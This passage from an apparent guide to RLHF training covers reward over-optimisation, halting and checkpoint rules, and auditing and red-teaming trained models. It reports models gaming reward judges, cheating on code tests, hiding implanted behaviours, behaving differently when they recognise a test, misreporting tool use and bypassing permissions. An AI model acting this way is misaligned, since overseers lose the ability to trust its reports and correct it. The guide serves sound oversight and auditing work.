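where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about ln M, moving further brings no more benefit. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 10.3 to 12.6, so ten times as many labels would increase the best gain by only about 11%.

To test this, they trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, but a version without the square root explained 99.0%, so the test barely distinguished the two. They also didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL than picking the best of many answers, so a KL limit from one method shouldn't be used for the other.

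The rise and fall also appears when a language model supplies the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o mini grading the answers against lists of criteria called rubrics. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded answers from a separate test set. On the medical test, both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31%. GPT-4o mini's score kept climbing, to 72%, but Claude's fell and was below its peak at step 600. On the science test, Claude's score dropped 22 points from its peak.

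Claude may be biased too, but a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down without bending it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a bias that changed with the policy could bend the curve. They used Claude only for periodic checks because it costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini. If Claude graded as many answers per check as GPT-4o mini graded per training step, checking every 20 steps would double the grading bill.

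There isn't always an early period of real improvement, however. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school maths problems. Other language models judged whether each answer was correct, without seeing the correct answer. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points on average. One judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 57% of the smaller model's answers at the start and 91% after 150 steps, while the share of answers that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Even a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted an answer that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

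When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by about 5 points, so the judges were the problem for that model. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with the correct reward.

Wang's results also show that accuracy on training samples can overstate a model's improvement. For the larger model with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points in 50 steps. The gain was only 3.5 points when the model always picked the most likely next token, which could be due to chance. Training had mostly raised the probability of the answer the model was already most likely to give. Teams should therefore generate test answers with the settings they plan to use after release.

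None of these experiments gives a KL limit that another team can copy. In one of Wang's combinations, the judge had become much easier to fool by the time KL reached 5 to 7, and in another by the time it reached about 14 to 16. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes severe over-optimisation in a 2.8-billion-parameter model at KL values that both a smaller and a larger model reached without immediate collapse.

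### When to halt a run

The team should write its halting rules before the run starts, when nobody yet has a promising result to protect. These patterns should stop a run:

| What the team sees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The training reward rises while the independent rating falls | Over-optimisation |
| One reward signal rises while another drops below its limit | The weights favour one signal too strongly |
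| Answers get longer but not better | The reward favours length |
| Refusals rise on harmless prompts or fall on harmful ones | A fault in the safety reward or its prompts |
| The KL divergence jumps between two checks | An unstable update or a coding error |
| The reward and the independent rating fall together | Unstable training |
| Readers find shocking answers | Possibly a fault that no metric covers |

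Halting at every low score would stop too many healthy runs. Suppose the team checks the independent rating 30 times and halts if it is ever more than 1.96 standard errors below a fixed reference. If quality hasn't changed and the errors are independent, each check has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, and the whole run has a 53% chance of at least one. Requiring two low results in a row cuts the chance of wrongly halting the run to about 2%. But a single shocking answer should be enough to pause the run while someone investigates.

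Software can apply such rules automatically. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that stops runs based on separate evaluation scores. In simulation, 98% of the runs it flagged were over-optimising, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy runs. Stopping every run at a fixed point flagged far too many healthy runs, so the separate scores helped distinguish healthy runs from over-optimising ones. Nobody has yet tested the system on records of real training.

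### The sign-flip bug

The best-known argument for letting people stop a run comes from Ziegler and colleagues. They were training a language model to continue stories in a positive tone when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. The model learned to write whatever people would rate worst. Reversing the reward would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural language. The instructions told annotators to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the story's opening was innocent.

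The researchers were asleep during training and found out only after it had finished. They wrote that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker stop the production line, could have prevented this by allowing any annotator to stop the run.

The reward chart would have been little help, because the software was successfully maximising the reversed score. Anyone who read a few answers would have noticed the problem at once. The team would probably also have caught the bug with a simple test before training, by running a plainly good answer and a plainly bad one through the complete training code and checking that the good one got the higher reward.

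### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a pause on a much larger scale. After a security incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to secure and red-team its research environments and extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development in response to safety concerns.

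OpenAI also described its rule for halting a run. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. It adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

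Under this rule, an unresolved alert stops the run. If staff had to confirm a fault before stopping the run, it could continue all night with nobody available, as in 2019. An unnecessary halt mostly wastes computing time, because the team can resume from a saved checkpoint. OpenAI's rule covers security violations but not drops in answer quality. A team could treat an unexplained fall in the independent rating the same way, perhaps with a longer deadline.

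Paused work had to meet stricter security requirements before it could resume. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company published the post. OpenAI was first doing smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, test the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. The post gives no threshold for that evidence, so outsiders can't tell what result would have kept the run on hold.

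Teams also need to test that the stop mechanism works. In another OpenAI run in September, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

### Saving and choosing checkpoints

The formula from Gao and colleagues also indicates how often to save. If s is a checkpoint's d divided by the value of d at the peak, the share of the best gain that the checkpoint keeps is

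s × (1 − ln s)

whatever the values of a and b. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in their runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Suppose quality peaks near step 240. With a checkpoint every 20 steps, the nearest one is at most 10 steps from the peak and loses less than 0.1% of the gain. With one every 120 steps, the loss is still only about 3%.

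Catching the peak therefore doesn't require frequent saving. The better reason to save often is that after a sudden fault, such as a coding error, the team loses all the work done since the last good checkpoint. A reasonable starting point is to save at every independent check, and more often if repeating that much training would be unacceptable.

The weights alone are enough to test or release a checkpoint, but not to resume training exactly. The optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, usually keeps two running averages for every weight and often a more precise copy of the weights. For a model of 8 billion parameters, the weights take about 16 gigabytes and the optimiser's data about 96. Thirty full checkpoints would take about 3.4 terabytes, so a team might keep the weights from every check and the full state from only some.

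A full checkpoint should also include:

- the position in the training data, its order and the state of the random number generators
- the version of every reward model, grading prompt and filter, with the weight on each signal
- the current β and the starting model used to calculate the KL divergence
- the version of the training code

If the team knows the data order, it can replay the batches before a fault or skip a suspicious one. The method of Yang and colleagues is a good example of a reproducible setup. It drops random criteria from each rubric, but derives the random seed from the prompt's identifier and the step number, so a restarted run would drop the same criteria.

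Developers should use the independent rating to choose a checkpoint, but picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the gain. On 200 test questions, an accuracy score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would still appear about 6 points better than average. Using the same questions for every checkpoint reduces this effect, but it also favours a checkpoint that happens to suit those questions.

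In *Autorubric* (2026), the researchers evaluated ten checkpoints. The one at step 25 had the best validation score, 0.795, and by step 45 the score had fallen to 0.629. They note that they hadn't fixed this selection rule in advance and that repeated scores on the same 81 prompts weren't independent confirmation. Answer length and the KL divergence gave no clear warning of the decline.

A sensible rule is to choose the earliest checkpoint whose rating is within one standard error of the best, provided its safety and refusal results are acceptable. This gives up little quality because the rating curve is nearly flat around its peak, and stopping earlier leaves the policy less time to exploit the reward. The team should then compare the chosen checkpoint with the starting model on new prompts. With human raters, 400 comparisons estimate the win rate to within about 5 percentage points.

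### Removing the cause before restarting

If the team restores a checkpoint and continues with the same data, reward and code, it should expect the same fault again. A different random order may delay the fault or make it harder to recognize. The team therefore has to find the cause before resuming training, using the separate reward logs and saved answers to decide where to look.

A coding error needs a fix and a test that would have caught it. If labels are faulty, the team has to correct them and retrain the reward model on the corrected labels. If the policy has learned to exploit the reward, the team can collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, including the exploitative ones, and retrain the reward model. In the example, one run to d = 10 gives a true reward of 0.79, but the formula predicts a total of 3.56 for two runs of d = 5 (1.78 each) with a new reward model for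 the second. Gao and colleagues reached this prediction by assuming that distances add up and that a and b stay the same. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), repeated retraining reduced over-optimisation, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

When rubrics supply the reward, better criteria help. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, while those trained on rubrics refined with varied, high-quality answers kept their gains for much longer. Yang and colleagues proposed dropping random criteria at each step, which makes it harder for a policy to rely on one shortcut. For their largest model, this raised the science score late in training from 50% to as much as 57%, but the score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak. Raising the KL penalty alone would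 probably only postpone the problem.

The checkpoint with the best score may already have learned to exploit the reward. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the judge had become noticeably easier to fool before accuracy on the training samples peaked. Returning to an earlier checkpoint, or even to the starting model, is therefore safer than it may look. Restarting each round from the original policy was also the most robust choice in the iterated simulations, although it gave the optimiser less freedom.

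The goblin case showed that the team should also remove any of the faulty model's answers saved as training examples. With the cause removed, the team can then rerun a short stretch past the point where the fault appeared before paying for the rest of the run.

### What monitoring misses

An independent rating is useful only if its errors differ from those of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. It copied 98% of the sentences in its news summaries and 71% of those in its Reddit summaries. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and the researchers think some annotators checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

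The researchers noticed the problem by measuring how much text the model copied. If they had collected more ratings from the same annotators, the model would still have looked excellent. The copied summaries were mostly accurate (55 of the 60 they checked), but copying wasn't the skill the researchers had wanted to teach. Like those annotators, a language model used as the independent judge can favor the same outputs that the reward favors, even if it is larger and comes from another company.

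Gao and colleagues' experiments leave out this kind of error because the model that supplied the labels also supplied the true reward. They also warned that their policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curve might not hold for policies that can.

Gradual changes can escape notice when reviewers compare each checkpoint only with the previous one. Suppose a verbal habit appears in 0.1% of answers and becomes 10% more common between checks. Neighbouring checkpoints look similar, but after 30 checks the habit is about 17 times as common and appears in 1.7% of answers. A reviewer who reads 200 answers from each end of the run would expect to find the habit in none or one of the earliest answers and in three or four of the latest. Reviewers should therefore also compare each checkpoint with the starting model. Comparing word counts in the same way, as suggested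 earlier for released versions, can reveal habits that nobody has thought to track.

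## Auditing the trained model

The trained checkpoint is a candidate to replace a version people already use. Before deciding whether to release it, the team has to find out how the two versions differ, including in ways nobody thought to measure.

### Comparing the old and new versions

In the basic comparison, the old and new models answer the same prompts, and a person or language model grades every answer for specific behaviours such as flattery, needless refusal and invented sources. The software should hide which model wrote each answer, because a grader who expects the new model to be better may mark it more leniently.

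An audit that compares successive models has to use the same prompts and grader for each. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for updating customer-service agents that tests every candidate on one frozen set of cases, separate from the live conversations it learns from. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared successive GPT‑5 models. They had to recompute some of the oldest model's scores because the graders had changed since its release.

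Using the same prompts for both versions also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the old version flatters the user 40 times and the new one 62 times. Both flatter on 28 of these prompts, so only the new version does on 34 and only the old one on 12. The difference is

(34 − 12) / 1,000 = 2.2 percentage points

with a standard error of

√(34 + 12 − (34 − 12)² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.67 percentage points

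The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 3.5 points. If each version had answered a different set of 1,000 prompts, the interval would run from 0.3 to 4.1, and the auditor would need about twice as many prompts to get the same precision.

### Two hundred measures, ten false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. An auditor who tests 200 measures this way should expect about 10 alarms from a harmless update. If the measures are independent, the chance of no alarms is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 29,000.

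The Bonferroni correction, which the earlier audit of reward models also used, lowers the threshold to 0.05/200, or 0.025%. A difference then has to exceed 3.66 standard errors instead of 1.96. The flattery result above, at about 3.3 standard errors, would no longer count as a change.

Alternatively, auditors can repeat the test on new prompts for each measure that raised an alarm, and accept the alarm only if the second result is significant in the same direction. The table compares the options when the real change is three standard errors.

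| Rule | False alarms expected if nothing changed | Chance of catching the real change |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10 | 85% |
| Bonferroni correction | 0.05 | 25% |
| Retest each alarm on new prompts | 0.25 | 72% |

With the Bonferroni correction, the auditor would need about two and a half times as many prompts to get back to an 85% chance of catching the change. Retesting is usually better because only about 10 of the 200 measures need new prompts, though it would still produce at least one false alarm after about one in five harmless updates.

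The measures shouldn't all have the same threshold. A developer could reserve half of the 5% for the ten most serious behaviours. Each would then have a threshold of 0.25%, with about a 49% chance of detecting the same change.

### Running real prompts through the new version

A fixed test set covers only the situations its authors chose. To forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, Williams and colleagues instead used real ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. The share of responses containing misbehaviour was the forecast. They tested several GPT‑5 models this way, using about 1.3 million conversations, and had language models grade the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

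OpenAI's usual test uses prompts that have provoked misbehaviour before. In the 13 cases where both this test and the forecasts applied and the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 12 times and the usual test 7 times.

The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT‑5.4, they were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the changes an auditor most wants to know about.

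The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live service. Without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

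Another forecasting error matters more for training on human feedback. The rate of responses flagged for emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, when the forecast was a slight fall to 10.6. One possible reason is that reliance may build up over many turns, while the method replaces only one response in a conversation with an older model. However, generating several new turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates in the researchers' early experiments.

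The same responses can show behaviour that nobody has listed. An automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT‑5.1, where it first appeared. After GPT‑5.4 came out, the researchers audited about 700,000 real responses and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. To keep the total risk of a miss at 5%, each kind can have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That requires an expected count of about 20, so the lowest rate they could reliably detect was

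20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.003%

In a service with 10 million single-response conversations a day, a behaviour just below this rate would still occur almost 300 times a day. There is also little evidence for the assumption that the audit detects every behaviour that appears ten times in the responses it covers, since calculator hacking is the only new behaviour it has been shown to catch.

Real prompts also don't look like tests. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can make any audit's results look better than they should. GPT‑5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for the simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

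The method is harder to apply to agents, because an unreleased model could do real damage if it repeated a task on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, and gave it access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past tool responses. A GPT‑5.4 judge shown a real and a simulated session did no better than chance at picking the real one.

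Auditors outside OpenAI can use public conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

### How an investigator agent works

An open-ended audit can also use new conversations generated by an investigator agent, a language model that prompts the target model, follows up on odd responses and reports suspected hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built one from Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare auditing tools on models with known hidden behaviours.

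The agent can write the target's system prompt and converse with it over several turns. The agent keeps a log of its observations and a separate list of suspected behaviours. When an answer looks unusual, the agent adds a hypothesis to the list and writes new prompts to test it. After the agent has written 25,000 tokens, the researchers ask it to reduce the list to ten predictions, and another language model checks whether any of them matches the hidden behaviour.

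One target gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation alone, because it had no reason to mention Anthropic. With a tool that made the target write users' messages instead of answers, the agent got messages in which the user claimed to work there. It then compared how the target treated users from different AI companies and reported the favouritism.

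### AuditBench

The benchmark has 14 behaviours, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations and opposing AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from 40,000 invented documents about a model that shows it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit its behaviour. According to their March 2026 announcement, the stronger method reduced confessions to about 1–2% of test prompts.

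The researchers tested 13 tool configurations with 16 runs per model, or 11,648 runs in total. The table shows some of the results.

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied contexts in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied questions with the start of the answer already written | 51.6% |
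| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Answers from the target with its internal activity pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The March announcement put the success rate with conversation alone at about 37%, slightly higher than the current paper does.

The three most successful tools use a second model to write 20 or 100 different prompts at once and return all the target's responses. These tools did better because their prompts were varied. When the agent wrote the prompts for the same three techniques itself, it found the behaviour in only 34.5–35.0% of runs, no better than with conversation alone.

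How the target model learned its behaviour mattered just as much. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The conversation-trained models are probably the better guide to RLHF, since they learned from examples of the behaviour rather than descriptions of it.

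The overall ranking of the tools is misleading for sycophancy. Petri did worse than conversation alone overall, but its summaries raised the number of runs that revealed the model's deference to mistaken users from 17 to 41 of 64. On another behaviour, withholding information from users who might harm animals, Petri reduced the number of successful runs from 60 to 37. A developer that cares about sycophancy should therefore choose tools by their results on sycophancy.

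Tools that read or change the model's internal activity had mixed results. On the document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. In one group of runs on the model that opposed AI regulation, conversation alone succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts, a sparse autoencoder in 8, and an activation oracle (a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words) in 14. But two of the tools that only vary the prompts succeeded in 15.

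### From evidence to the right conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, to see whether their output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well in this test often failed to help the agent.

Sometimes the agent didn't use its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the target model continue a raw text, it never did. In other runs, the tool misled the agent. Models pushed towards honesty often produced false confessions, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

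The agent also misread good evidence. One target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for sycophancy. Another target cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

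A developer should judge an auditing tool by whether the auditor reaches the right conclusion with it. People should also read the evidence as well as the agent's report, because they may interpret the evidence differently from the agent.

### What a success rate of 58% means

A run counts as a success if any of its ten predictions is right. If only one prediction in a successful run matches the hidden behaviour, a 58% success rate means about 1 prediction in 17 is correct. In a real audit, someone has to check every prediction without already knowing the hidden behaviour.

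With ten guesses, an agent can also succeed by luck. If it always submitted the same ten common suspicions, including flattery, deference and encouraging emotional attachment, it could be right about three of the 14 behaviours (21%) without asking the target anything. Since every target has a hidden behaviour, the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model. A developer can estimate this by running the same agent on the old version and having someone compare the reports without knowing which is which.

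Repeating the audit helps less than the average discovery rate suggests, because the agent finds some behaviours nearly every time and others almost never. If every behaviour had a 35.5% chance of discovery in each run, seven runs would give a 95% chance of finding a given behaviour. A behaviour with a discovery rate of 1 in 16 runs would need 47 runs for the same chance, and those runs would produce 470 predictions to check.

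The implanted behaviours also differ from faults that arise in RLHF. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of the model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than a fault that emerges from broad training. But RLHF doesn't usually train a model not to admit a particular fault, so in that respect the benchmark may be harder than a real audit.

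Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had implanted. Their software samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an agent looks for anything unexpected. The agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what causes the behaviour. In one case, a model made a coding error because the parameter names misled it.

These experiments tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, all of which had helped in earlier audits of specially trained models. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools made its predictions better than those it made from the transcript alone. Their output usually included descriptions of both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

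Auditors can often answer such questions more directly by changing the prompt and sampling again. With 30 responses to each version of the prompt, the difference has a margin of error of up to about 25 percentage points, so auditors need more samples to detect smaller effects.

### Model diffing

An investigator agent that sees only the new model has to guess which of its behaviours are new. Model diffing compares a model with its predecessor, or with any other model, and looks for systematic differences without needing a list of behaviours to test.

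The simplest methods need only the models' answers. For *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 WildChat prompts. In one method, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, and the software groups similar descriptions into hypotheses such as "the new version uses more tables". The other method looks for sparse autoencoder features that are active more often in one model's answers. The researchers then checked the hypotheses from both methods on 500 other prompts.

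Both methods found a formatting change between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that Google hadn't documented. The researchers confirmed it by counting the answers with tables, whose share had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Both methods also found harmful advice in the answers of a model trained on risky financial advice, although it appeared in response to only 3.4% of test prompts. Only the language-model method detected that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

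Kempf and colleagues also tested a third model, which they chose because it assumes that the user is a woman. Both methods missed this hidden behaviour. The assumption never appeared in the model's answers to these prompts, so comparing the answers could not have revealed it.

A difference that is invisible in the answers may still appear in the probabilities behind them. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both versions on the same ordinary web text and calculate, for each token v,

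Δ(v) = logit of v in the new version − logit of v in the old version

One recommended audit measures changes in token logits at 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts. At each position, the software records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

The researchers tried this on a model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, for example that they give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The model was then trained further to hide these beliefs. The top tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another of the beliefs, and overall the tokens related to at least a third of the 52. The choice of text matters, since a belief about colour words in Spanish answers came up only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

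These matches are clues rather than findings. Kocher and colleagues knew the 52 beliefs, whereas an auditor would see "chocolate" and have to work out what it meant. The matches "Math" and "Tech" would be much less useful. But the method needs few resources, and it suits faults like the goblin habit, where a word becomes slightly more likely everywhere before it is common enough for people to notice.

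Goodfire, an interpretability company, uses the same difference to make rare behaviour more frequent. It samples from

amplified logits = new logits + α × (new logits − old logits)

where α is a positive number that the auditor chooses. Suppose that one token determines whether an answer is harmful, and that training has raised the odds of that token from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. At α = 1, the amplified odds are about 1 in 100, so the auditor needs about 300 samples instead of 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the harmful answer. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

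Other methods compare the models' internal features. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a network that learns which features two models share and which belong to only one of them, even if the models have different designs. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the network found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party that Meta's Llama model lacked. When the researchers suppressed this feature, Qwen began discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. The feature appeared in all five repetitions of the analysis, which is good evidence that it wasn't a chance result.

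But one comparison can produce thousands of features, and few of them matter for safety. Anthropic suggests that such a tool might have flagged GPT‑4o's flattery before the April 2025 update, but as of March 2026 its researchers had not tried the method on a frontier model. It can also be hard to tell whether a feature comes from the fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a way to check this by training a sparse autoencoder in stages to separate the effect of the new model from that of the new data.

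No form of diffing reveals a fault that both versions share. If the old version already flattered users, the auditor would need to compare the new one with the model from before preference training.

### Audits in system cards

Some developers now publish audit results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, describes Anthropic's procedure. An investigator model conducts 2,300 sessions with each target model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. It can simulate users and tools, write the beginning of the target's answers, and rewind a conversation to try something else. A separate model then scores the target on about 30 aspects of behaviour, such as honesty and safety.

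The system cards present these scores alongside reports from staff who tried the model, findings from monitoring its use inside the company, and a review of the training data. Anthropic also assessed Claude Mythos Preview before its staff could use it widely.

In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit. Anthropic later reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Readers need a confidence interval to interpret such a change, because with 30 scores tested at the 5% level, one or two would appear to change by chance.

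The scores also don't estimate how often users will see a fault. If none of the 2,300 sessions showed a particular behaviour, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.13% on its rate, but only for sessions based on scenarios like these, which Anthropic's staff wrote to explore unusual situations. If the investigator and the judge come from the same model family as the target, they may also share its blind spots.

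In some of its system cards, Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to explain why the model misbehaved, claiming for example that it considered bypassing its permissions legitimate. After their negative result, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal claims as only suggestive evidence. They also recommend that system cards separate what the tool revealed from what anyone could have learned from the transcript alone.

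### Behaviour tied to rare contexts

All these audits are best at finding behaviour that appears often. In AuditBench, the agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion through conversation alone, because the targets showed them in nearly every response. It often did not encounter behaviours that depended on a particular topic or type of user.

Suppose a model encourages people half the time when they say they have stopped taking their medication. If 1 conversation in 10,000 contains such a message, the behaviour appears in 0.005% of conversations, and an auditor needs a random sample of about 60,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

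Sampling more heavily from risky subjects makes this much easier. If all of these messages occur in conversations about health, and those make up 1% of traffic, about 600 health conversations are enough. The auditor can still estimate the overall rate by giving each health conversation less weight. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for rare failures but haven't yet added it to their method. An auditor who already suspected the exact situation would need only five prompts, so a deliberate search for bad contexts can find failures that random sampling misses.

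Old conversations don't help when a model is used in a new context. When a developer first gives a model access to users' email, for instance, the logs contain no examples of what people will ask it to do there.

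## Red teaming the trained model

A red team chooses a harm, writes prompts that might cause it and adjusts them based on the model's answers. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trace the term to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team modelled Soviet behaviour. They also cite a warning from the older literature that red teaming "is not an audit", because treating it as one may make people less willing to share what they know about weaknesses.

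### Planning the exercise

The team should write down its main choices before anyone starts attacking the model. Feffer and colleagues offer a long list of questions for this purpose. The table shows how a developer might answer some of them for the previous section's example, a model that encourages people who have stopped taking their medication.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | The model encourages someone to stop a prescribed medicine |
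| Version | The release candidate, once with its filters and once without |
| Attackers | Six psychiatrists and pharmacists, 40 members of the public and one attacking model |
| Effort | 200 situations, with 50 attempts at each |
| Success | Two of three clinicians judge that the answer could lead someone to stop |
| Person responsible | The head of post-training, who has to fix the fault or justify leaving it within five days |

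Attackers given a narrow target test it thoroughly but will probably miss everything else. Broad instructions allow them to find problems nobody expected, though attackers with little time tend to stick to whatever works quickly. Some organisations start with a broad round and use its results to choose narrower targets for later rounds.

A red team learns different things from testing a model with and without its filters. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer in 20% of attempts and a filter blocks 95% of those answers. Users of the complete product would then see a harmful answer in 1% of attempts. A team that tested only the complete product wouldn't learn how heavily safety depends on the filter, and a team that tested only the model would miss faults in the surrounding software. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the work of Microsoft's red team,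 which aims to imitate real attacks on complete systems.

The developer should name in advance the person responsible for acting on the red team's recommendations, because red teams often can't enforce them. Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, since its employer wants to release the model. An outside team is freer to recommend blocking a release but usually has no power to block it.

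### Choosing the attackers

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises from the early years of chatbots, including those for GPT‑4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. The attackers were selected experts, large groups of paid workers or volunteers, or other language models.

The large groups usually had 30 to 50 minutes per task and concentrated on harms that were easy to provoke, so they may not have tested the difficult ones. Experts had more freedom and sometimes had access to versions without safeguards. In two cases, red teaming continued for six or seven months before release. But whoever selects the experts influences which harms they look for. Feffer and colleagues think that giving a large, varied group plenty of time and open-ended instructions could reveal a wider range of problems, but none of the six exercises did this.

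Language models can make far more attempts to elicit harmful output than people can. However, a program has to check which attempts succeeded, and this method will miss any harm that the program doesn't detect.

### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

An early experiment at Anthropic compared four ways of building a chat model, each at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on the models.

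| Type of model | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Plain | One example conversation in the prompt |
| Prompted | Fourteen examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation |
| Rejection sampling | Generated 16 answers and showed the two that a preference model scored as least harmful |
| RLHF | Trained to score well on the preference model |

The attackers didn't know which model they were talking to. After each message they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, which doubled their chances of provoking a bad answer and produced a preference pair for training. At the end of each conversation, they rated their success from 0 to 4.

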